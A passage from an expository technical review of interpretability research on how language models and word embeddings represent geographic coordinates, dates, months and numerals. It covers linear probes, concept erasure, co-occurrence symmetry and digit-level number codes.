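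| Cardinal directions | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| Economic terms | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

Country names still matter most, and climate words affect latitude more than longitude, as before. But the drop for country names is less than a quarter of the 0.41 drop in the March version, and the new probe still reaches about 0.37 for latitude. The larger training set is a likely reason, since a probe trained on nearly 27,000 places can pick up weak signals in the remaining 280 directions, while one trained on 80 cities has to rely on the strongest signals.

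The original probe may have used country names even if the drop is small, because the new probe may get the same information from elsewhere in the vector, as in Jiang's example.

### Subtracting what static vectors predict

Barenholtz then turned to the activations of Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B. GloVe's word directions cannot be projected out of these directly, because the entries of a GloVe vector and those of an activation have nothing to do with one another. The solution is to learn a translation. A ridge regression on the training items finds the matrix B that best predicts each name's activation a from its static vector s. Every activation then splits into two parts:

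a = sB + (a − sB)

The first part is what the static vector predicts, and the second is the residual. The regression does not use the coordinates or dates. A new linear probe fitted to the residual shows how much of the location or date can still be recovered without the static part.

The static part made up a third or less of the activations' variance but accounted for most of the probe's accuracy. For Llama-2-7B, removing it lowered R² on latitude and longitude from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on which static vectors were used.

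Barenholtz ran two controls for this result. The first removed a random subspace that accounted for the same share of variance. The second assigned the static vectors to the wrong names, so that Oslo might get the vector for Lima, to check whether the regression itself causes the drop regardless of which vector belongs to which name. Both controls left the probe's accuracy almost unchanged.

The drop is therefore real and specific. The part of Llama-2's activations that a probe uses to predict location overlaps heavily with what static vectors contain.

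### Why a true map would fail the same test

An activation that contained the value itself would also lose most of it, so this loss does not show that the probe was reading word associations.

We can check this with the five invented cities from the toy example. Suppose one entry of a model's activation is each city's exact temperature, so a probe on this entry has an R² of 1. The count of "snow" predicts the entry very well, giving 3.8 degrees for city A, 9.4 for city B, and so on. Subtracting those predictions leaves 0.2, −0.4, 1.0, −1.6 and 0.8. A new probe fitted to these remainders has an R² of about 0.01, so they are nearly useless for predicting temperature, even though the original entry recorded it exactly.

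The same calculation works for a realistic, imperfect entry. Let the entry be y + e, where y is the true value, scaled to have a variance of 1, and e is noise with variance v, unrelated to y or to the static vectors. Before the subtraction, a probe's R² is 1/(1 + v). If the static vectors explain a share S of the variance of y, the subtraction removes that share and leaves the noise in place. A new probe then has

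R² = (1 − S)² / (1 − S + v)

For latitude in Llama-2, an R² of 0.88 corresponds to v = 0.136. GloVe explains 0.47 of the variance in latitude, so the expected R² after the subtraction is 0.53²/(0.53 + 0.136), or 0.42. The last column below gives the range of the formula's results when S is the GloVe or word2vec score.

| Model and target | Before | After the subtraction | Expected for a noisy true value |
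|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, coordinates | 0.88 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.33–0.42 |
| Pythia-2.8B, coordinates | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20–0.29 | 0.27–0.33 |
| Llama-2-7B, year of death | 0.78 | 0.29–0.33 | 0.32–0.39 |
| Pythia-2.8B, year of death | 0.70 | 0.21–0.25 | 0.27–0.33 |

The actual drops are slightly larger than the formula gives, but the difference doesn't mean much, because a single noisy entry is only a crude substitute for an activation of thousands of numbers. A model with a real but imprecise map would have produced nearly the same results.

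The ablation with country names has the same weakness. If each place name's vector contained its latitude, the vectors for "norway" and "kenya" would too. Latitude would probably be among the main directions along which the vectors for country names differ, so the ablation would delete it.

An R² of 0.27 to 0.39 after the subtraction shows that Llama-2's activations contain information about location that is not a linear function of the static vectors. That information could come from finer associations, like those in Wikipedia2Vec's entity vectors, or from an internal map.

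### Subtracting the country or the century

Static vectors and activations both encode which country a place is in, and this might account for all of their overlap. To test this, Barenholtz removed country membership from the activations for places and century of death from the activations for historical figures.

The method is again a regression, this time from a one-hot code. With 200 countries, for example, each place gets a list of 200 numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 in its own country's position. The best prediction of an activation from this code is the average activation of the places in that country. Subtracting it leaves only how the activation for Marseille differs from the average French one. (Ridge regression's penalty on large weights makes this slightly inexact.)

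*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from vectors, proves that no linear classifier can detect a category better than a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same mean vector. Subtracting each country's mean meets this condition because it sets all the means to zero.

After the subtraction, R² was at most 0.01 for every target in both models. The subtraction removed a fifth to a quarter of the variance of the activations for places, and under 4% for historical figures.

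Most of this collapse follows from arithmetic alone. A town's latitude is its country's average latitude plus a remainder. Once all countries have the same mean activation, no linear probe can recover the country average. The remainder accounts for 4% of the variance in latitude, 3% in longitude and, when people are grouped by century, 0.4% in year of death. Even if the activations contained every town's exact latitude, a linear probe could not score much above 0.04 after this treatment.

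The right measure here is therefore the ordering within groups, not R². An exact map would still order the towns of each country perfectly, with a correlation of 1. The next table gives the correlations that Barenholtz found, with latitude before longitude for places. For the third row, Barenholtz also removed whatever the static vectors predict beyond country or century. The fourth row is the control for the third, with a random subspace of the same variance removed instead.

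| Removed from the activations | Llama-2-7B, places | Llama-2-7B, figures | Pythia-2.8B, places | Pythia-2.8B, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Country or century | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Also the static part | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Also a random part instead | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.09 |

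The language models weakly encode the order in which historical figures died within a century, but this ordering disappears after removing the part of the representation that static vectors predict.

The result for places is different. Removing the static part reduces the ordering within countries more than removing a random part does, so some of that ordering overlaps with static associations, but most of it remains. This is the best evidence for the value account from these experiments, because a model that only sorted places by country and broad region would have no such ordering left. It is not decisive, because richer associations with a village's surroundings could also produce the ordering, and an average of GloVe's vectors for the words in the village's name would miss most of those associations.

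Barenholtz also ran the reverse comparison, joining the static vectors to the full activations. This raised R² by at most 0.01, so the activations already contain nearly everything in the static vectors that helps a linear probe predict a place or date.

### Erasing one property damages others

Researchers first developed these removal methods to hide attributes such as gender from systems that should not use them. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly fits a linear classifier and deletes the directions it uses. One round is rarely enough, because several directions often carry part of the same attribute. The result is a single matrix, the product of all the projections. Elazar and colleagues later used INLP on BERT.

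INLP depends on the classifiers finding the right directions. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that classifiers often fail to do this, even in favourable conditions. Suppose one entry of a vector encodes gender perfectly, another encodes profession, and the two are correlated in the training data. A gender classifier could ignore profession without losing any accuracy, but training selects the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. If profession helps to separate the people nearest the boundary, giving it some weight widens the gap. The resulting direction mixes gender with profession, so projecting it out damages the information about profession.

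In experiments on four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that INLP removed more of the features for the main task as those features became more correlated with the unwanted concept, until the main classifier was guessing at random. When they applied INLP to a classifier that did not use the concept, the classifier either became less accurate or began to use the concept.

*LEACE* avoids training classifiers. It computes the removal directly from the covariances between the vectors and the labels:

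r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean vector. W rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. This edit changes the vectors the least, on average, of all linear edits that hide the concept from every linear classifier.

Even this cannot protect a property that is correlated with the one removed. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved as much for properties with two values, and the core of the argument takes only a few lines. Say that 80% of European towns in a dataset are northern and 30% of other towns are. Suppose also that a representation encodes only north and south, so that northern towns have the mean vector N and southern towns the mean vector M, in Europe and elsewhere alike. The European towns then have the mean 0.8N + 0.2M, and the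 others 0.3N + 0.7M. To hide continent from linear classifiers, these two means must be equal:

0.8N + 0.2M = 0.3N + 0.7M, which gives 0.5N = 0.5M, and so N = M

Northern and southern towns now have the same mean vector, and no linear probe can separate them. The representation contained nothing about Europe beyond what latitude implies, yet removing "Europe" also removed the latitude information. The only alternative is to let the vectors of European and other towns differ among northern towns, or among southern ones, which would leave continent detectable within those groups.

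He and colleagues tested the theory on image models, using 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. Their formula used statistics of the original vectors to predict how much accuracy on one attribute would drop when the other was removed, and the measured losses followed the predictions.

Country alone explains 96% of the variance in the latitude of places. Both accounts therefore predict a large drop after removing anything related to countries.

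### What remains and what the model uses

All of Barenholtz's removals alter stored vectors and end with a new probe, so they leave open whether Llama-2 itself uses the part removed.

Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a grammatical property by removing it from the representation and measuring how much the model's word predictions worsen. A linear probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. But removing this information left BERT's word predictions as accurate as before, at 94%. Across the six properties they tested, a probe's accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removal worsened predictions.

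Removing a property can also remove information correlated with it, so they added a second control to the random directions. They gave BERT the correct labels as extra inputs and retrained only the final step. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the damage. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech, but for grammatical relations it rose from 7% to only 74%, so the removal had also destroyed other information.

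*LEACE* and mean projection, a simpler method based on differences between group means, cause much less of this collateral damage. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, INLP had to remove 779 directions to erase grammatical relations, which left BERT with an accuracy of 9%. Mean projection removed 41 and left it with 79%, and *LEACE* left it with 87%. Removing 41 random directions changed almost nothing, and restoring the labels returned accuracy to about 97% under both mean projection and *LEACE*, so BERT does use grammatical relations.

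Conversely, a linear probe can miss information that is still present. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, no linear probe could find it there. A few layers later, a probe's accuracy was only 6 to 13 percentage points below normal. The information had survived in a form that linear probes miss, and later layers made it readable again. The same could be true of a town's latitude, even though a linear probe finds almost no trace of it at the layer tested after the country's mean activation is subtracted.

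## Months, years and maps: how distance shapes co-occurrence

Removing the static part of an activation could not separate the two accounts, because static word vectors already contain much of the information about places and dates. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how the vectors come to contain it. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the interval between them, so "June" appears near "July" more often than near "December". The same is largely true of years and places. If co-occurrence depends on distance in time or space, vectors learned from co-occurrence alone will reflect that distance, and the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

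### The matrix behind word embeddings

Levy and Goldberg's proof links word2vec vectors to PMI when the vectors have enough dimensions, but it does not settle what a few hundred dimensions keep. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for a close approximation of word2vec. Their answer uses a normalised co-occurrence matrix, a table with one row and one column for each word:

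M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ is the share of all neighbour pairs made up of words i and j, and PᵢPⱼ is the share expected if the two words occurred independently. The city that occurs near "snow" 16 times instead of the expected 2 has an M* entry of 2 × (8 − 1)/(8 + 1), or 1.56. The tropical city, which occurs near "snow" half as often as expected, has an entry of −0.67. When a pair occurs about as often as expected, M* is almost equal to PMI with natural logarithms. If two words never occur together, PMI is minus infinity, but M* is −2.

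The 2025 paper replaces word2vec's training loss with the first terms of its Taylor series, gives each word the same vector whether it is the centre word or the neighbour, and fixes how much each word pair counts. Up to a constant factor, the loss then becomes

‖WWᵀ − M*‖² + constant

Each row of W is one word's vector, so WWᵀ contains the dot products of all pairs of words. Training adjusts the vectors to bring these dot products as close as possible to M*.

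The best vectors come from the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector v is a list with one number per word that M* only rescales, so that M*v = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. M* is the sum of λvvᵀ over all its eigenvectors, and keeping those with the largest eigenvalues loses the least. With d dimensions, the vector of word i is therefore

wᵢ = (√λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), …, √λ_d v_d(i))

up to a rotation. Training learns these directions one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalue. The proof holds only for the simplified loss, but on Wikipedia the resulting vectors closely resembled those of word2vec in their main directions and their benchmark scores.

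### Twelve months on a circle

Number the months from 0 to 11, and suppose the entry of M* for two months depends only on the number of months d between them, counted the short way round the year. December and January, for example, are one month apart. Call this entry c_d. Each row of the 12 × 12 table is then the row above shifted by one place, so the table is a circulant matrix.

The eigenvectors of every circulant matrix are waves, also called Fourier modes. To see why, take the wave cos(30°km), which completes k cycles a year, and multiply the table by it. The result for month m is a sum over all twelve months. The month d places later and the month d places earlier together contribute

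c_d cos(30°k(m + d)) + c_d cos(30°k(m − d)) = 2c_d cos(30°kd) × cos(30°km)

This is the original wave times a number that does not depend on m. Adding up all the contributions gives the original wave times

λₖ = c₀ + 2[c₁ cos(30°k) + c₂ cos(60°k) + … + c₅ cos(150°k)] + c₆ cos(180°k)

The corresponding sine wave has the same eigenvalue. As an invented example, let c₀ be 1 and let the entries halve with each further month, down to 1/64 for months half a year apart:

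| Cycles per year (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 2.95 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The wave with k = 0 gives every month the same number, so it does not affect how the months are arranged. The next eigenvalue belongs to a cosine and a sine with one cycle a year. They give month m the coordinates (cos 30°m, sin 30°m), multiplied by a common factor, so the months lie on a circle in calendar order, 30 degrees apart. The pair with two cycles a year adds a smaller circle on which neighbouring months are 60 degrees apart and January coincides with July.

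Real text comes close to this pattern. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) counted co-occurrences in 17 million words of Wikipedia, after separating the month "May" from the verb. The interval between two months alone explained 87% of the variance in the co-occurrence entries for month pairs. In the embeddings, the median step from one month to the next was 31 degrees on the first circle and 66 degrees on the second.

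The circle does not depend on word2vec's training method either. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a network to compress and reconstruct lists of which words occur in a passage. The months again formed a circle, and words such as "Christmas" lay next to the months they occur with. Because of this placement, "December" in a passage helped the network reconstruct "Christmas".

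### Years and places

Years do not wrap around, so the earliest and latest have neighbours on one side only. Karkada and colleagues space them evenly from x = −1 to x = 1 and assume that co-occurrence decays with distance as exp(−|Δx|/σ), which fits the Wikipedia counts well once a constant is added. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. With σ = 1, the first wave completes about two thirds of a cycle and the second slightly more than one. The first rises through most of the range, while the second is low at both ends and high in the middle. Plotted against each other, they form an arch, an open curve with the earliest years at one end and the latest at the other.

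The Wikipedia embeddings of the years from 1700 to 2020 formed such a curve, but with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the war years that their co-occurrence with other years depends on more than distance in time.

Places have two coordinates, so their vectors lie on a curved sheet instead of a curve. The theory gives no exact formula for unevenly spaced places, such as the 48 contiguous US states. Karkada and colleagues therefore built a table in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between two states and computed its eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors change slowly across the map, for instance from one side of the country to the other. The leading directions in word embeddings and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, look similar to these eigenvectors. This is weaker evidence than the results for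 months, because the comparison is visual and they also chose by eye how fast co-occurrence falls with distance.

### Why a linear probe can read the position

A linear probe that reads the year must approximate the straight line x with a weighted sum of these waves. Slow waves make this easy. With σ = 1, a multiple of the first wave alone reaches an R² of 0.95 for x. The second wave adds nothing because it is symmetric about the middle, but the third raises R² to 0.99.

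Positions on a circle are harder to decode because the position number jumps where the end of the cycle meets the beginning. One sine wave gives an R² of 0.61, three give 0.83 and ten give 0.94. Karkada and colleagues prove that with r directions, the unexplained share of the variance shrinks roughly as 1/r for a sequence and as 1/√r for a map, if slower waves have larger eigenvalues. They tested this on embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020, and the error on the training years fell about as predicted.

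Vectors that contain only distance-dependent co-occurrence should therefore give a high R² for year or latitude. The waves may also help explain why probes failed on the continents that Barenholtz left out of training, because a sum of waves that approximates a straight line over four continents need not continue that line over the fifth.

### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

If the circle came only from sentences that mention two months, it should disappear when those sentences are removed. Karkada and colleagues tested this by editing the table of co-occurrence counts, although they describe the test as removing the sentences. For every pair of months, they replaced the actual co-occurrence with the chance level, which sets M* to 0, and left the other entries in the 25,000-word table unchanged. Deleting the sentences would have been a slightly different test, because it would also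 have lowered some of the months' counts with other words, such as "snow" in a sentence about December and January.

The months still formed a circle in the right order in the 1,000-dimensional embeddings (leaving out "May", whose use as a verb shifts its position). The dot products between months were close to the co-occurrence values that the edit had erased.

Whether the circle disappears depends on the number of dimensions. In the idealised theory, vectors with as many dimensions as there are words reproduce every entry of the table, including the new zeros, and the circle disappears. Vectors with 1,000 dimensions can keep only the strongest patterns in the table, and the time of year is one of them because it affects many words besides the months. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach".

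To test this explanation, Karkada and colleagues built embeddings from a much smaller table containing only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the entries between months set to 0. The months appeared in the right order, but not when the researchers replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen".

### A hidden variable shared by many words

The explanation has a simple mathematical form. Let t be the time of year that a passage is about. It is a latent variable, meaning that it influences which words appear even if the passage never states it. Each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

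P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is largest at 0 and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently of one another once t is fixed, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

K depends only on the gap between the two peaks, so the circulant pattern follows from the model and no longer needs to be assumed.

Suppose g is a cosine wave of height 0.8. A word that peaks in January is then 1.8 times as frequent as usual in passages about January and 0.2 times as frequent in passages about July. The average product of two such waves is 0.32 if they peak together and −0.32 if they peak half a year apart. Two January words therefore occur together 1.32 times as often as they would by chance, and a January word and a July word occur together 0.68 times as often, even if no sentence compares winter with summer.

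This also explains why the circle remains after the edit. The eigenvalues for the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the edit changes only the 144 entries for pairs of months. With enough seasonal words, the edit hardly changes the leading eigenvectors.

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025) had earlier developed a similar model for attributes with two values, such as male and female or singular and plural. They used it to explain why "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In a combined model, season and the two-valued attributes occupy separate directions, so the circle can coexist with other kinds of meaning.

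### How much carries over to language models

These proofs all concern word embeddings, and they assume that M* has no negative eigenvalues, which is false for Wikipedia. Karkada and colleagues show that a weaker assumption is enough to predict the shapes, but the theory then usually gets the overall size of the waves wrong.

The evidence for language models is empirical. In Gemma 2 2B, activations for months form a circle and activations for years form an open curve, much as the theory predicts. One departure from the theory is that 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations, because the model processes years digit by digit.

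Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, tested how well word statistics predict what happens inside a model's layers. A layer uses attention to bring information from other tokens into the current one. For each pair of tokens in the vocabulary, the researchers measured the average attention from the first to the second over a large body of text. Using these averages in place of the model's actual attention, they could predict how each token's average activation changes from layer to layer, in models from GPT-2 to the much larger Qwen-3-14B. Predictions based on co-occurrence were less accurate, although co-occurrence and average attention correlate strongly.

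Early in training, replacing all attention in three Pythia models with its average did not make their predictions worse, but later it did, as the models learned to use the particular context. Co-occurrence is therefore a plausible source of a trained model's average geometry, but it cannot describe everything the layers do with a particular sentence.

### The night sky, chords and family trees

The theory should also apply to other shapes. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven models unfinished sentences such as "in star atlases X lies close to", replacing X with the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In all but one model, a linear probe could recover an object's position on the celestial sphere from a few leading directions of the activations, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees in the best cases. They asked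 whether co-occurrence could explain this spherical representation.

Storan and colleagues extended the theory to any symmetry and used it to predict the eigenvectors for objects in the sky. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the eigenvectors are spherical harmonics, which are waves on a sphere. The three slowest are the coordinates of a point on the sphere, and finer patterns follow in a fixed order. Five of the seven models showed this order.

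Storan and colleagues also looked for the sphere in text, using word embeddings from four stargazing guides totalling 131,000 words. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings and the true positions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects and 0.92 for the best subspace in Mistral Large 2, one of the seven models. The guides are a favourable sample, because the researchers chose them from 24 astronomy books for a correlation between co-occurrence and position. Wikipedia text 130 times as long showed no such correlation, perhaps because names such as "Aquarius" and "Phoenix" mostly refer to other things there.

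The same theory correctly predicted that major and minor chords in Bach's chorales form the circle of fifths, the standard ordering of keys in music theory. But it applies only where co-occurrence has an approximate symmetry, and Storan and colleagues expect many families of words to lack one.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) applies the approach to categories, which have no quantity to encode. Words closer together in a family tree of concepts occur together more often. The leading eigenvectors should therefore separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. Both word2vec embeddings and the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to choose its next word followed this pattern. Nava and Wyart conclude that such geometry "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it".

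### Does such a feature encode the value?

One answer is that the month circle encodes the time of year, even though it arises from co-occurrence. The circle does not depend on any particular word, since it remains even when every co-occurrence between months is removed, and many different seasonal words can restore it. Those words are all related to the time of year. A feature that places "December", "ski" and "snow" together because all three belong to winter varies with the time of year, whatever words express it, as the value account requires.

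The opposing answer is that the feature encodes which words occur together, and matches the value only where co-occurrence does. The kinks in the curve of years support this, because 1943 and 1953 are as far apart in time as 1883 and 1893, yet the wars distort the position of 1943. The geometry also contains only distances, so, like the maps made from newspaper articles, it doesn't determine which point is January or which direction time runs.

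The sky sphere is another reason for doubt. When asked directly, gpt-oss-120b gives the coordinates of over 70% of the objects to within one degree, yet its sphere is the hardest to read of all the models'. Its precise knowledge of positions must be available in some other form. In the other models, the sphere became much weaker when the prompts were about an object's age or brightness instead of its neighbours in the sky.

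A circle, an arch or a high R² is consistent with both answers, so the informative cases are those where wording and value conflict, such as "May". When Gemma 2 2B is given the word alone, the activation for "May" stays away from its place among the months in every layer. After "The month of the year is", the activation moves towards the circle through the layers. The feature thus follows the month meant in the sentence more closely than the words "May" usually occurs with. This is only modest evidence that features encode quantities, because "month" and "year" in the prompt also typically occur with the month and not with the verb.

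## Numerals: magnitude, digits and periodic features

Unlike the spelling of "May" or a city's name, a numeral's spelling determines its value, but a language model does not always receive the spelling. Llama 3 has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. It looks up one vector for "47" and another for "48", and it has to learn from surrounding text that 47 ends in 7 and that 48 is larger by one. Llama-2 and Mistral-7B instead split "47" into "4" and "7" and have to combine the digits in their layers.

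Researchers have variously proposed that a model stores "47" as a position on a number line, as the separate digits 4 and 7, or as the values of several sine and cosine waves.

### A position on a number line

Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-2 and Mistral-7B addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits and fitted ridge regression probes to the activation at each number's last digit. R² was high at every layer, and probes with a hidden layer did no better than linear ones. But at every layer, fewer than half of the estimates were within 1% of the true number.

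Both results can be true because the numbers vary so much in length. The dataset had 1,000 entries for each number of digits. If the numbers of each length are evenly spread, a probe that uses only the length reaches an R² of 0.99 for the logarithm of the number. Even an R² of 0.9999 would leave a typical error of about 6% in the number itself. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the estimates fell into bands, one for each length, but by layer 10 they closely followed the numbers themselves.

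The probes estimated log₂(x) instead of x because regression on numbers of such different sizes is numerically unstable. Since the logarithmic scale was chosen in advance, the experiment could not show whether the model uses one.

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) measured how models space numbers internally. They had each model copy numbers from 1 to 20 and numbers close to 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten, then found the direction along which the activations varied most. Their measure β is the factor by which the gap between neighbouring groups grows at each step. β is 10 on a linear scale, where the gap between 1,000 and 10,000 is ten times the gap between 100 and 1,000, and 1 on a logarithmic scale, where the gaps are equal. The six models had β values between 0.54 and 1.33.

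When they instead chose the direction that best predicted the numbers, as a probe does, β was higher in every model. For Mistral-7B it rose from 1.05 to about 15, though with a large margin of error. The same model can appear to space numbers logarithmically or evenly, depending on how researchers choose the direction.

Larger numbers usually take up more tokens, so AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the test with random letter strings of matching lengths. In Pythia-2.8B, the strings formed nearly the same line as the numbers, with a β of 0.53 compared with 0.54 for the numbers, so length could explain much of that model's line. In GPT-2 Large, the strings were in almost no order.

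*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) largely avoids the problem of length by using 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, of which 25 are single tokens in Llama 3. In the layers with the clearest pattern, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83 to 88% of the variance in the distances between activations, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14 to 32%. Cacioli points out that this is compatible with successful linear probes, since a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range. However, 16 of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards end in 0, so the test could hardly detect a feature that depends on the last digit.

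Activations also fit a line less well in ordinary text. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, collected numbers from web pages and labelled each with its order of magnitude. Linear probes predicted the label with an R² of 0.54 to 0.69 in three models. But the average activations for each order of magnitude did not lie in sequence along a line, and describing them took four or five directions.

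### Base-10 digits

A model that stored 833 only to within 1% could not distinguish it from 830, yet models often add such numbers correctly. To explain this, Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, studied the errors models make in addition. If a model added numbers as noisy positions on a line, its wrong answers to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, should mostly be close, such as 831 or 834. Models are more likely to answer 633 or 823. In 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, and for sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit.

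Levy and Geva then trained a separate probe for each digit. A digit t in base b corresponds to a point on a circle:

(cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))

In base 10, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart on the circle, and 9 is next to 0. Each probe predicts two coordinates from the activation, and the angle of the predicted point gives the digit. Trained on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000, the probes recovered every digit of 91% of new numbers for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral-7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In most other bases, they were right at most 20% of the time. In base 2,000, where the whole number is a single digit, they were right less than 1% of the time.

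That last comparison is weak evidence against a stored value, because neighbouring numbers on the large circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so a slight error gives the wrong answer. The failure in bases 9 and 11 is stronger evidence, since their digits are about as far apart as those of base 10. The probes' success on Llama 3 is also striking, because the model receives "375" as one token rather than as separate digits.

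To test whether Llama 3 uses these circles, Levy and Geva rotated one by half a turn while the model answered questions such as "375 + 0 =". This should add 5 to the digit without carrying, so rotating the tens circle should change 375 to 325. The model gave the exact predicted number in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Moving the activation along a linear probe's direction towards a chosen number worked in under 1% of cases. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model also represents the number in some other form, or had already passed it on before the layer they changed.

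Zhu and colleagues had found something similar in Mistral-7B. When the model was adding 5678 and 1234, they replaced the activation at the "6" with the one from the same place in 9999. The answer became 7212, which is 5978 + 1234, so the swap changed only that digit. Pushing the activations at the end of the question along their linear direction also affected the answer, making it larger in up to 73% of cases. A coarse magnitude and separate digits can therefore both influence the same model.

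### Sines and cosines of several periods

A periodic code stores a number n as the pair

cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)

for one or more periods T. The pair is a point on a circle that n goes round once every T steps. For T = 10, the number 7 is seven tenths of the way round, at 252 degrees, and 17 is at the same point after one full turn more. The table gives the pairs for three numbers.

| n | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 |
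|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | (−1, 0) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.90, 0.43) |
| 17 | (−1, 0) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.48, 0.88) |
| 22 | (1, 0) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (0.31, 0.95) | (0.19, 0.98) |

Each pair depends only on n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T. The numbers 7, 17 and 22 all leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so they have the same pair for T = 5. Periods 2 and 10 separate 22 from the other two. Because 7 and 17 differ by 10, they have the same pair for every period that divides 10, but different pairs for periods such as 3 or 100.

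The periodic code overlaps with the magnitude and digit codes. With a period of T = 10, it is the same as Levy and Geva's circle for the units digit. A wave with a period of several thousand rises steadily over the numbers up to 999, so it encodes magnitude, like the slow waves for years in Karkada and colleagues' theory.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe for this code using the vectors for 0 to 999 in the fixed token tables of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. The probe compresses a token's vector to 100 numbers, compares the result with a list of sines and cosines for each of the 1,000 candidates, and outputs the candidate that matches best. Each number has only one vector, so they tested the probe only on numbers left out of its training.

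The sine probe identified the exact number with near-perfect accuracy in almost every model, and consistently outperformed linear and logarithmic probes. Those two probes must produce a value that rounds to the right number, which is a harder task than selecting from a list, as the sine probe does. A fourth probe allows a fairer comparison because it has the same design as the sine probe, except that its list contains each number written in binary. It also did worse than the sine probe. The probes scored zero on random vectors and on the real vectors assigned to the wrong numbers.

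The sine probe performed poorly on one model, OLMo 2 32B, whose number vectors show little of the wave pattern. Yet that model gets only 0.05% of simple additions wrong, so a failed probe is poor evidence that a model does not represent numbers precisely.

### How the form of the probe decides the finding

Suppose a model stored the numbers from 0 to 999 only as waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. Since these waves repeat every ten numbers, a linear probe for a number's value could explain at most the variance within each block of ten, which is 8.25 out of a total of 83,333, an R² of 0.0001. The probe's output would show almost nothing about the number's size, even though the waves encode its last digit.

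Conversely, a magnitude accurate to 1% places 847 between 839 and 855, which is not precise enough to tell whether it is odd. A linear probe would still have an R² close to 1. Together the two codes identify the number exactly, because 847 is the only number in that range ending in 7. The number encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) is designed to use such a combination, joining waves whose periods are powers of ten to a logarithmic magnitude and a marker for the sign.

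In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues extended the sine probe from the token table to the layers, using numbers in ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. The probe was over 90% accurate in most layers of six models, and a probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the others. Across the token tables of eight models, the entries for numbers shared the same 63 strongest wave frequencies, but the entries for other words did not. However, probes trained on sums written as formulas transferred poorly to ordinary sentences.

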